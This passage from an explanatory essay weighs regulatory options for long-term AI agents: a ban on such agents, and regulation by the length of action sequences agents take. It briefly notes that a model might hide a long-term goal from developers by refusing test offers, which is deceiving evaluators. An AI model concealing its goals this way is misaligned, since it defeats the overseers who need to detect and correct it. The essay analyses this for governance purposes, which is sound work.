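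Such a ban wouldn't depend on developers detecting a hidden long-term goal after training, which is a considerable advantage if a model can hide one by refusing every savings box it is offered. But it would also prevent people from using capable long-term agents that were safe, and regulators would need to decide what counts as a long-term agent. A rule that applied only to single models could fail to cover the engineer's program, because neither of the AIs it uses has to be a long-term agent by itself.

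*Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Regulators could observe these sequences more easily than goals, and the engineer's program would produce a very long one. But the length of a sequence is a poor guide to how far ahead an agent cares. A manager that wants only today's crates might take thousands of actions before closing time, while one that wants crates for decades might need only one, an order to buy the region's only glassworks.
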